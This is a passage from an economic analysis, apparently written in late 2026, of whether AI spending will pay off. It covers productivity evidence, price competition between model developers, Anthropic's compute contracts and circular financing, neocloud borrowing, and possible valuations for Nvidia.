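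A new survey could provide an earlier test. The executives in the Baslandze survey expected their implied gains to rise from 0.6% in 2025 to 1.8% in 2026. If a new survey finds 0.6% again, excessive optimism among executives will be a more convincing explanation for the shortfall than a delay in the gains. Yotzov and colleagues also plan to repeat their questions twice a year.

### Computers after 1987

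Supporters of the J-curve often point to computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." According to CSIS, labour productivity grew by only about 1.5% a year from 1987 to 1995, although personal computers were already common in offices. Growth then accelerated sharply. Li's figures compare the later periods.

| Period | Labour productivity, yearly growth | Adjusted total factor productivity, yearly growth |
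|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 2005 to 2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

Much of the improvement in the 1990s came from companies that used computers rather than made them. The Economist cites retailers, which reorganised their deliveries and stock control. Electric motors had followed a similar course, in that factories gained little until their owners redesigned the buildings around the motors.

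CSIS doubts that the comparison helps the optimists. Hours worked were rising from 1987 to 1995, and output growth jumped from about 3% a year to 5% in the boom that followed. In the recent pickup, output growth has barely changed and hours have been weak. That difference matters, but some of it may come from lower immigration and an ageing population, which would hold down hours with or without AI.

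Today most companies rent AI by subscription, while a few technology companies buy the equipment. In the 1990s, companies bought their own computers, and that investment explained roughly half of the productivity gains. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that renting could help AI spread faster, since a small firm can start without buying hardware. But firms would still have to do work such as redesigning warehouses, which accounted for much of the delay with computers.

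The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that the economy has entered a long period of fast productivity growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the model gives a 57% chance based on labour productivity and 21% based on adjusted total factor productivity. Run on data ending in 1997, during the 1990s boom, it gave similarly mixed results, with labour productivity again producing the higher estimate, so the early years of a boom can 

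look like this. The comparison doesn't show how often similar results have appeared without a boom following, and weak productivity in the first half of 2026 has since made the adjusted total factor productivity measure look worse.

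## Could AI be valuable while the companies selling it earn little?

Competition has already made the prices of older and smaller AI models collapse, so most of the value of those models goes to users. Developers can still charge a lot for their newest models, but by one measure, rivals' cheap models are only about six months behind.

### How the price divides the value

Suppose an AI model does a task that is worth $100 to the user and costs the seller $5 to serve. The task creates $95 of value, and the price determines how the user and the seller split it.

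| | One seller | Several close rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $60 | $7 |
| Seller's profit | $55 | $2 |
| Consumer surplus | $40 | $93 |
| Total value | $95 | $95 |

Rivals push the price down because each would rather win the customer at $7 than lose the sale at $8. A lower price can also create value. Someone who would gain only $20 from the task won't pay $60 for it but will pay $7, and that sale adds another $15 of value.

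The seller's profit still has to cover the cost of training. If the model cost $10 billion to train, a seller with no rivals recovers that after about 180 million tasks, while a seller with close rivals needs 5 billion tasks.

Most real cases fall somewhere between the two. A better model's work might be worth $100 to the user, and a slightly worse rival's $90. If the rival charges $7, the better model's seller can charge up to $17 before the user is better off switching. The seller can charge the extra $10 only until the rival catches up.

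### Nordhaus's estimate

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep only about 2.2% of the value their innovations create. Working from national totals, he used productivity growth in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001 to measure how much innovation had cut costs, then used prices and profits to estimate how much of that saving companies had kept. He put their share at about 7% at first, shrinking by about 20% a year as competitors caught up.

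For example, an invention that saves society $100 a year forever is worth $1,000 today at a discount rate of 10%. If the innovator earns $7 in the first year and 20% less each year after that, its profits are worth $23 today, or 2.3% of the $1,000.

NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary of the study, suggests dot-com investors may have overestimated how much of this value companies could keep.

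The estimate covers only profit above a normal return on capital, so it doesn't imply that data centres will lose money. It is, however, a reason to doubt share prices that assume much more than a normal return. It is also an average over half a century of innovations, many of which were easy to copy. A few companies that can afford to spend billions on each model may keep a larger share of the gains. Even a 2.2% share could be a lot of money. If AI raised world output by 5%, or about $5.5 trillion a year, that share would be about $120 billion a year.

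### What users gain without paying for it

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated the consumer surplus from AI in the United States. In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The share who refused each sum gives a demand curve. On average, users wanted $124.50 to give up the tools for a month. Multiplied by 115 million users and 12 months, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, reports that the total had reached $183 billion by July 2026, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

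National accounts miss most of this value because they record what people pay, and most users pay little or nothing. The estimate is rough because nobody in the survey actually had to give up AI, and a minority of users account for much of the total. Half would have accepted about $11 to give it up, but about 12% refused even $500, and that group contributes at least $60 of the $124.50 average.

No seller could charge the average user anything close to $124.50, because the question was about losing every AI tool at once. Someone who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Google's Gemini.

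Collis calculated that about 93% of the American gains from generative AI in 2024 went to consumers, but that figure is probably too precise. The calculation applies the average value from 2025 to users in 2024, although a small survey in December 2024 found a median value of only 52 cents a month. It also counts all revenue as a gain to sellers, even though the largest sellers were losing money. It provides little information about companies that buy AI, and large customers account for about three-quarters of Anthropic's revenue.

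### Which models are getting cheaper?

The price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of running a model to reach a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Epoch AI had earlier found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but it measured the price per token, and newer models often use more tokens to answer the same question.

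Customers who always want the best model have had no such savings. The cost of running the leading models through these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models became larger and did more reasoning. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds a similar split in token prices, which halved about every 1.1 years for cheap models but followed no clear trend for the most expensive ones. Du's data are limited, and even the curve for cheap models fits them loosely, so the exact rate is uncertain.

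Lower prices don't necessarily mean lower profits, since costs may fall just as fast. Gundlach and colleagues separated the effect of falling costs from that of shrinking profit margins by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers have little margin to lose. They concluded that more efficient models and software, which cut costs by a factor of about three a year, explained more of the decline in prices than competition did. That fits Anthropic's accounts, in which serving customers took only 15% of revenue in the first half of 2026.

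Price competition has since intensified. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the changes at the two companies. IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, gives the prices of OpenAI's mid-range Terra and of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

| Model | Price per million output tokens, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | $25 |
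| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | $15 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra | $12 |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 | $10 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.20 |

OpenAI announced Luna in June at $6 and cut the price by 80% five weeks later. OpenAI's own chart suggests that at the old price Luna would have been worse value than a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. New chips could hardly have lowered costs that much in five weeks. Either most of the original price was profit, OpenAI found large savings in software, or it now sells Luna close to or below cost.

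*China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) links Chinese competition to both the price cut and Anthropic's decision to abandon a planned price rise for Sonnet 5. In September, both companies released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*).

But OpenAI did not cut the price of its most capable model in July, and it raised the price of a faster version. Moonshot charges more for Kimi K3 than OpenAI does for Terra. Dean Baker's *AI Bubble Monitor* (CEPR, 2026) put Moonshot's June price at $3. Baker's claim that Chinese models cost a fifth or a tenth as much as American ones is therefore out of date for some of them. Chinese developers apparently also charge more when they have a model that customers particularly want.

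### How readily do customers switch?

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied purchases on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose from hundreds of models. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. The open-weight share of tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, but fell back to 25% by December. Many buyers were therefore willing to pay about ten times as much for a closed model. They may have valued abilities that the tests don't measure, or better privacy and support.

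Customers move quickly to new models. None of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 existed in February, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in the year. But Anthropic's new Sonnet models mostly took business from older Sonnets, which suggests many customers stay with a supplier they like.

OpenRouter data probably overstate how easily companies switch models, because OpenRouter's customers can do so without rebuilding their connection to each supplier. Demirer and colleagues also examined Microsoft's Azure cloud, where about half of firms used only one model in a given month by mid-2025, and most of the others did more than 90% of their work with one model. The Azure data understate how easily companies switch, because at the time Azure offered few popular models from anyone but OpenAI.

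### Will competition remove the profits?

Baker thinks AI companies could earn little even if AI greatly raises productivity. He argues that most users will never need the best model, just as most people don't need the most powerful computer. He counts about a dozen strong developers in China and five in America, and companies can run many of the Chinese models on their own machines. He also thinks some early demand was wasteful, because employers rewarded staff simply for using AI. 财新网's *AI巨头出现“降价潮” AI应用或向更低成本模式转变* (2026) reported in June that large companies and start-ups unhappy with their AI bills were turning to cheaper models, some of them Chinese.

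Baker points out that Chinese models processed about 40% more tokens than American ones on OpenRouter in the first week of July. But if they charged a fifth as much per token, they would have collected only about 22% of the two groups' combined revenue. Anthropic's revenue still grew by nearly half in the third quarter.

*Russell's Teapot*, a working paper from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, lists four signs that the boom has peaked: an AI price war, cash shortages at AI companies, trouble in private lending, and high inflation with weak growth. Its main argument, however, is that AI's productivity gains will be too small to justify the spending even without these problems. That argument supports the view that AI will create too little value, rather than the view that competition will keep AI companies' earnings low.

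One reply from optimists is that few companies can afford to compete. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Demirer and colleagues counted ten developers of closed models in April 2025 and still ten in December, while developers of open-weight models multiplied. High costs limit the number of sellers, but they don't stop them from undercutting each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed this summer.

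A shortage of compute protects prices more directly. A developer gains nothing by undercutting a rival if it has no spare chips to serve the new customers. But much of the benefit goes to the owners of the chips, as when Anthropic paid $5.0 billion for short-term compute in a single quarter. The protection also ends when the shortage does, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year.

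Customers may also find it costly to switch suppliers. A bank that has connected a model to its records, tested its answers and trained its staff would have to repeat some of that work with a new supplier. This is plausible, but there is little public evidence of how much switching costs. The concentrated use on Azure fits the argument, though firms may have stayed because they were satisfied with the model they had. Even so, Spellbook, the legal software company, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI.

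The most ambitious reply is that the leader will stay ahead because each model helps build the next. METR's tentative estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before gives this some support. If only one company had that advantage, its lead would grow with every model, but its closest rivals can also use their models to build better ones, and developers with weaker models can train them to imitate a stronger model's answers.

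An AI company's profits depend heavily on how long its lead lasts. In October, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models newer than that, so it mostly sells what cheap open-weight models cannot yet match. Those models of Anthropic's took roughly four months to earn back the cost of the research behind them, so a six-month lead leaves time for a profit, but a three-month lead might not. A widening gap over the next few years would be good evidence that the lead reinforces itself.

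### Railways, fibre-optic cables and chips

Investors have lost money before on things that people kept using. British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, after companies raced to build lines, some of which competed for the same passengers. By 1850 the country had about 6,000 miles of railway, and trains still run on much of it.

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. Engineers also learned to send more data through each fibre, which made the glut worse. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with reported assets of $22.4 billion. Singapore Technologies Telemedia later bought 61.5% of the reorganised company for $250 million, which valued all its shares at about $400 million. A 10% return on $22.4 billion is more than $2.2 billion a year,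 but on $400 million it is $40 million. The new owners could therefore profit at prices that had bankrupted the company, and internet users got cheap capacity for years.

AI chips would not be such a good inheritance. Fibre-optic cable can lie unused for a decade and still carry video when demand arrives, whereas a chip may be obsolete after five or six years. Suppose a company spends $100 million, divided as Alphabet divides its technical infrastructure investment, with $65 million for servers and networking equipment and $35 million for data centres. If the equipment lasts five years and the buildings last twenty, only about $26 million of the original investment is left after five years. A buyer would get a building with a power supply, but would need new chips. (Fibre networks needed new electronics too, but the cable itself lasted.)

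The railway comparison therefore works best for the competitive case, in which the chips are in use. It is less reassuring if chips sit idle because demand comes late. But a glut of chips would not last as long as a glut of cable. If companies stopped buying chips, much of the excess would be obsolete within a few years, and prices could recover for the surviving companies.

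## How does doubt about AI's value affect demand for compute?

Much of the demand for compute depends on expectations of what AI might earn in the future, so it could fall even while paying customers use more AI. So far, doubt has mainly hurt neoclouds, which need loans to buy their chips. Orders from the large AI developers have held up better, partly because long contracts commit them to pay.

### Four kinds of demand

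AI companies want compute to serve paying users, to research and train new models, to use internally, and to hold in reserve for the future. Nobody publishes how the whole industry's compute divides between these uses, but individual companies' figures give some idea.

| Use of compute | What the demand depends on | Best indication of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying users | Proven value, since customers already pay | 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 |
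| Training and research | Expected value of future models | The other 73% |
| Companies' own use | Partly proven, as when AI sells more advertisements | Meta, which buys mostly for itself, accounts for about 19% of the four largest buyers' planned capex |
| Capacity reserved for the future | Expected value | $900.9 billion of obligations at Anthropic, which spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter |

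These shares have different bases, so they cannot be added together. But they suggest that proven value supports only a small part of demand. Customers outside the industry spend perhaps $95 billion to $150 billion a year on AI. If every developer spent 15% of that revenue on serving these customers, as Anthropic did, they would use $14 billion to $23 billion of compute a year, less than 4% of the $640 billion that chip owners need. Even at twice Anthropic's cost, the share would be about 7%.

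Free ChatGPT users also need compute, which OpenAI provides partly in the hope that they will subscribe later or look at advertisements. Some internal uses of AI are easier to value than others. Alphabet can measure whether a better model helps it sell more advertisements, but the value of an assistant for its own engineers is harder to measure. Some hyperscalers rent chips from neoclouds for their own AI teams, according to ABI Research's *Hyperscalers Tap Neoclouds to Run Internal AI Workloads*.

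Research budgets can therefore affect demand for compute more than sales do. If Anthropic had halved its research and training compute in the first half of the year, its paid usage would have had to more than double to keep its total compute demand the same.

### Wait, or build before a rival does?

A company that builds a data centre and then finds too few customers cannot get most of its money back. That makes it valuable to wait and see how strong demand is. But a company that waits may lose its place in the queue for chips and electricity, and its customers may sign with a competitor.

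Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, and demand is equally likely to be strong or weak, but nobody will know which for a year. A data centre built now will be worth $18 billion if demand is strong and $4 billion if it is weak. A company that builds now will therefore gain $8 billion or lose $6 billion, an average gain of $1 billion.

If the company waits, it can find out whether demand is strong before deciding to build. If demand is strong, it gains $6 billion, because the data centre is worth only $16 billion after a missed year of income. If demand is weak, it doesn't build and loses nothing. The average gain is $3 billion, so a company without rivals should wait.

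If a rival builds first, by next year it will have taken the nearest power supply and the best customers. A data centre the company builds then would be worth only the $10 billion it costs, so waiting gains nothing. If the company builds now and shares the market, its data centre will be worth either $17 billion or $4 billion, for an average gain of $0.5 billion after the $10 billion cost.

| Company's average gain | Rival waits | Rival builds |
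|---|---|---|
| Company waits | $3 billion | nothing |
| Company builds | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |

The two companies would do better if both waited, but each has to guess what the other will do. With these numbers, a company should build if it thinks there is more than an 80% chance that its rival will. If both build and demand is weak, they lose a combined $12 billion.

Greater doubt can make waiting the better choice again. Suppose the data centre would be worth $4 billion more than before if demand is strong, and nothing if demand is weak. Its average value hasn't changed, so a firm that builds alongside a rival still gains $0.5 billion on average. But a late data centre would now be worth $14 billion if demand is strong, so waiting gains $2 billion on average even if the rival builds. Firms will keep racing to build only while they expect to lose more by being late than by building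 when demand turns out to be weak.

Companies can also build part of a data centre now and wait on the rest. If the building and power supply cost $3.5 billion and the chips $6.5 billion, a company in the original example could secure the building now and buy chips only if demand is strong. With a rival already building, it would gain $5 billion or lose $3.5 billion, for an average gain of $0.75 billion, slightly better than building everything at once. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic does something similar in a programme called Anthropic Direct, securing data centre space early and delaying chip orders until its needs are "more certain".

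A company unsure of AI's value can wait most cheaply by not signing new data-centre leases. In early 2025, Quartz reported that Microsoft had cancelled plans for about two data centres' worth of capacity and that Amazon had paused talks on some new leases. Both companies called this normal capacity management. Microsoft was then planning to spend $80 billion in its financial year, compared with $170 billion for 2026, so the cancellations were a poor guide to its later spending.

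### How a forecast becomes an order

A single forecast can lead several companies to place orders. Anthropic estimates how much compute it will need in 12 to 18 months and promises to pay for it. A cloud company can use that promise to borrow money and order chips, and the chip designer then orders memory and other parts. Anthropic still owes the money if it becomes less optimistic a few months later.

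When it announced its Series H funding round, Anthropic listed agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and five from Google and its chip partner Broadcom. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, ten gigawatts would cost the owners about $380 billion up front.

Tully counts seven contracts in Anthropic's October prospectus, worth $630 billion in total, of which about 70%, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable.

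Anthropic's firmest contracts are with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. According to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, each sets a minimum, and Anthropic can end the agreement only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic can also cancel any Microsoft capacity that never arrives. If it spends less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, with some exceptions.

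The contracts with SpaceX are much easier to leave. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on them by 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which it expects in December 2026. But either company can leave with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice as early as possible, it would pay at most about $19 billion from December onwards, less than a sixth of the $120.5 billion.

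### Why the totals differ

Newspapers and analysts have published very different totals for Anthropic's commitments because the October prospectus left the totals in its table of commitments blank. They had to add up contracts from the text, and they made different choices about what to include. Amendments in November supplied the totals.

| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Sean | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
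| $441 billion | Tully | The non-cancellable part of seven contracts |
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Future purchases from cloud partners |
| Up to $567 billion | Forlini | Planned spending on compute |
| $630 billion | Tully | All seven contracts, including those Anthropic can cancel |
| $895.4 billion | Cape Fear Advisors | Commitments of every kind, as of the 2 November amendment |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | Purchase and lease obligations, as of the 10 November amendment |

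The lowest figure comes from Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), and the upper limit of $567 billion comes from Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). The highest figure, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), is the most complete, but it includes some spending on things other than compute and payments almost twenty years away.

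Even the figures for a single supplier vary. In May, Idaho Business Review's *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) gave a reported total of $200 billion for Google. The October prospectus put the minimum at about $114.5 billion, and the first amendment raised it to $121.3 billion. Zinner could not establish whether the $200 billion covered the same agreements as the minimum. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for additional capacity on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, but Google is only one of the suppliers.

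The payment dates are a better guide to demand over the next few years than the total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and expects to owe $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If it kept spending 57 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, it would need revenue of about $124 billion in that first year, compared with an estimated annualised $80 billion at the end of October. The remaining $381 billion averages about $117 billion a year, which would require annual revenue of about $206 billion. Anthropic has committed to payments based on a forecast of rapid growth, although it also has a large cash reserve to help cover them.

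About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is less certain, because someone can end the contract or because the supplier still needs something, such as a loan, a site or a permit. For example, Anthropic's commitment to the neocloud Lambda falls by $34.9 billion if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its building. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that only about $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion is due by September 2027.

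Doubt about AI's value can stop an order for chips even if Anthropic wants them. A neocloud's lenders have to believe that Anthropic will still be able to pay in several years. If they don't, the neocloud cannot build and won't order the chips, even with a contract for hundreds of megawatts.

The rest of the industry also depends on a few companies' growth forecasts. Idaho Business Review cites a report, which Reuters could not verify, that Anthropic and OpenAI account for more than half of the $2 trillion in future sales that the major cloud companies have under contract. If both developers have overestimated their growth, much of that $2 trillion is at risk at once.

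### Suppliers that finance their customers

Amazon's deal with Anthropic is an example of circular financing, because Amazon is funding a customer that will use at least some of the money to buy compute from Amazon. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to buy about $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to provide up to $15 billion more in three equal parts as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of compute capacity. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036.

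Such a deal could make demand look stronger than it is. If Anthropic had no other money, Amazon would be paying itself and recording the payment as cloud revenue. But the full $20 billion would cover only 18% of the $110 billion, so Anthropic has to find the other $90 billion from customers, lenders or other investors.

*Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an International Monetary Fund (IMF) review of the largest deals of this kind, covering 14 since 2023. AI companies received about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. The equity equals about 21% of the commitments, close to the 18% in Amazon's deal. Equity and debt together equal about 68%, but that could overstate how much of the money returns to the companies that supplied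 it, because outside lenders may have provided some of the debt.

*IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies receiving the investment hold about $320 billion of the debt, and that a handful of them account for most of the financing and the revenue promises. If such a customer gets into trouble, its supplier faces a double loss, which the IMF calls "wrong-way risk". In April the IMF thought the effect on financial stability was modest, but by October a fall in the value of AI companies was one of its three main concerns for financial markets.

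Defenders reply that suppliers have long financed their customers. General Motors set up a finance company in 1919 to lend money to car dealers and buyers, and the demand for cars was still real. A supplier may also understand a customer's business better than a bank does. But most car buyers repaid General Motors from wages that didn't depend on car sales, whereas an AI developer can repay its supplier only if AI sells. A closer comparison is Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment that lent heavily to new telecommunications companies in the late 1990s. Many of those companies failed when the boom ended, and Lucent lost customers as well as money it had lent them.

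A good test is whether the customer earns enough from outsiders to pay its supplier. Anthropic's revenue comfortably exceeded its compute bill in the third quarter, while OpenAI's costs at Microsoft alone exceeded its revenue in 2025. By this test, the defence is convincing for Anthropic now but was weak for OpenAI last year.

### Buying chips with borrowed money

Some data centre debt does not appear in the accounts of the company that uses the chips. Cape Fear Advisors describes a separate company, set up for the purpose, that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. This separate company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying rent and the chips couldn't earn enough elsewhere, Broadcom, which helped sell the chips, could have to repay the lenders. Broadcom also offers Anthropic a credit line specifically for paying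 its rent.

Hyperscalers are borrowing more because capital spending is taking most or all of the cash they earn. Stan reports that hyperscalers now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds (which rating agencies consider relatively safe), up from less than 1% in 2024. Oracle raised $43 billion of debt and only $5 billion of equity in its 2026 financial year, according to *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confidence* (Gibson, 2026).

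Neoclouds are less able to absorb a fall in rents. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* cites reports that renting out GPUs leaves a margin of 14% to 16% after labour, power and depreciation. At a 15% margin, a neocloud with revenue of $40 million would keep $6 million. If it had borrowed $75 million at 8%, it would owe all $6 million in interest. A 10% fall in rents would then cause a $4 million loss, even if every chip stayed in use.

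Neoclouds also have to repay some loans long before their chips have earned the money. In October, Nebius took a 364-day loan from Citi while it waited for the market in riskier bonds to reopen, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). A chip earns money over perhaps five years, so a company that borrows for one year has to find a new lender when the loan comes due. If lenders have lost confidence by then, the company could fail even if all its chips are rented out.

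### Is compute scarce?

Rental prices are the best evidence of whether compute is scarce, because a shortage should raise them and a glut should lower them. In April, Lee and Greenbaum found that rents for two older Nvidia chip models were still high. In the third quarter, Anthropic paid significantly more for short-term compute than for similar capacity under its long contracts. In a glut, short-term compute would probably be cheaper than compute under long contracts, because the owner of an idle chip gains from any rent above the cost of running it. Compute was therefore probably scarce last summer, at least for a large buyer that needed it quickly.

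McKinsey expects the hourly rent of a given GPU to fall by half or more over five years as better chips arrive, so a fall in the rent of one GPU model doesn't prove there is a glut. A sudden fall in rents for new and old chips together would be a stronger sign. A fall by half over five years is about 13% a year. If rents on all the chips in a $720 billion investment fell at that rate, the owners would need about $400 billion of revenue in the first year, compared with $493 billion if rents fell by 25% a year.

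It is harder to judge how much installed capacity is in use, because cloud companies rarely publish the figure and their contracts can hide idle chips. If Anthropic rented 100,000 chips and used only 60,000, the owner would still receive rent for all of them, and the data centres would look full to outsiders until the contract ended. Developers' use of compute is therefore a better measure of demand than the share of capacity that owners have rented out.

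New neoclouds keep entering the market. Contrary Research found that they include the shoemaker Allbirds, a whiskey importer and a television production company. Their arrival is consistent with a shortage of compute, because high rental prices for compute would attract them. But companies with no data-centre experience also tend to appear when investors will fund almost anything connected with AI.

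The research firm Gartner warns that $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure is at risk of write-downs, in which owners admit that assets are worth less than their accounts show (Dina, 2026, *AI infrastructure spending*). That is almost twice the $1.8 trillion that Goldman Sachs estimates companies have invested since 2022, so companies could presumably still cancel much of the spending.

### Why forecasters have cut their numbers

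Spending forecasts were still rising in October, when TrendForce raised its estimate of 2027 capex growth at nine large companies from 50% to 60%, according to Telecompaper. On this year's base of $957 billion, the change adds about $96 billion to the 2027 forecast.

In November, SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). The firm cited slower growth in AI developers' new revenue, tighter financing, and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centre capacity. At Epoch AI's estimate of costs, the delayed capacity represents about $220 billion of investment. Anthropic's accounts also show revenue growth slowing, with quarterly revenue rising by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, compared with $6.8 billion in the second.

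Bloomberg Intelligence made the largest cut in December. It lowered its forecast of neoclouds' capex for 2027 to 2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion, according to 中财网's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026). That cut averages about $129 billion a year. Bloomberg Intelligence also reduced its forecasts for Microsoft by 11% and Amazon by 2%, which would lower their combined spending by only about $23 billion if applied to this year's plans.

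Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts attributed their forecast cut mainly to expensive borrowing and problems with permits and construction, rather than to weak demand from customers. 何映辰 (2026), in *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成*, adds that the lower forecasts for Microsoft and Amazon partly reflect a push for tighter control of data centres after the American midterm elections. High government bond yields also make all borrowing more expensive, whatever lenders think of AI. But nervous lenders will charge a neocloud more than they charge Microsoft, so some of the cut probably reflects doubt about AI's value.

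Bloomberg Intelligence expects capex growth to slow from about 40% in 2027 to less than 10% in 2028, which would still leave spending at a record. Slok said in early December that growth in the hyperscalers' AI capex may already have peaked. Some firms can still raise money, though. On the day that news of the neocloud cut came out, the trading firm Jane Street agreed to invest another $3 billion in CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds.

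Rents could help to separate the two explanations for lower spending. They should fall if customers want less compute and chips become idle, but stay high if builders cannot get loans or permits and less new capacity arrives. The SpaceX contracts could provide an early test, because Anthropic can start giving notice in January 2027. Cape Fear Advisors thinks Anthropic would give up this capacity first, since it is expensive and Anthropic wants to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. If Anthropic keeps paying $3.1 billion a month, the most likely reason is that the replacement is late or that it needs both. SpaceX can also end the contracts, and would have good reason to if another customer offered a higher rent.

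## What would chip makers be worth under each answer?

Nvidia was worth about $3.35 trillion on 4 December 2026. A rough valuation puts it at $6.3 trillion in the profitable case, $3.6 trillion in the competitive case and $1.4 trillion in the shortfall case. The biggest uncertainty is how many chips customers will buy once they stop adding compute so quickly. Chip sales could fall sharply then, even if people use AI more every year.

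### Nvidia's sales and commitments

NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Total revenue was about twice as much as a year earlier. Net income was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue.

Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, which has an extra week, according to the outlook in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. Total revenue would grow by 12%, but revenue per week would grow by only 4%, compared with 20% in the latest quarter. Nvidia also expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72%.

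Nvidia's forecast for the following fiscal year, which ends in January 2028, is much bolder. In August it expected revenue to grow by about 70%, while analysts had expected 44%, according to Kyal (2026), in *Nvidia postQ*. In November it raised that target by tens of billions of dollars. Growth of 70% from this year's likely revenue of $424 billion would bring next year's to about $720 billion. Forecasts of customers' spending support a figure of that size. If the nine companies TrendForce follows spend $1.5 trillion in 2027, 65% of it goes on computing equipment and Nvidia gets three-quarters of the equipment spending, it will receive about $730 billion.

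To meet this demand, Nvidia raised its commitments to suppliers from $119 billion in the spring to $279 billion in July, according to Manufacturing Dive, and to $390 billion in October, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). At next quarter's expected gross margin, sales of $720 billion would cost Nvidia about $205 billion to produce, so it has committed to nearly two years of production at that rate. Of the July commitments, 96% fall due by the end of fiscal 2029, according to NVIDIA's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary*.

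Nvidia's sales depend on a few buyers. In the first half of fiscal 2027, three direct customers provided 16%, 15% and 13% of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales*. These customers may not be the companies that use the chips, because Nvidia's direct customers include manufacturers that build servers for others.

Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, puts Nvidia's data centre sales in the latest quarter at $60.1 billion to hyperscalers and $47.5 billion to everyone else, including neoclouds and AI developers. A year earlier, the second group bought $16.1 billion, according to Nvidia's *Q227 Revenue by Market Platform Slides*. Those other customers accounted for 56% of the year's growth in data centre sales, and lenders to the neoclouds among them have become nervous.

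### Why chip sales can fall while AI use grows

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute. Buyers want 50% more by the end of the year and have to replace 20% of what they already own, so they order 70 units. The next year they start with 150 units and want only 10% more, so they order 45 units, 15 for growth and 30 for replacement. Chip sales fall by 36%, even though the world now has 165 units of compute and presumably uses more AI than before.

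The general rule is

orders = existing stock × (growth rate + replacement rate)

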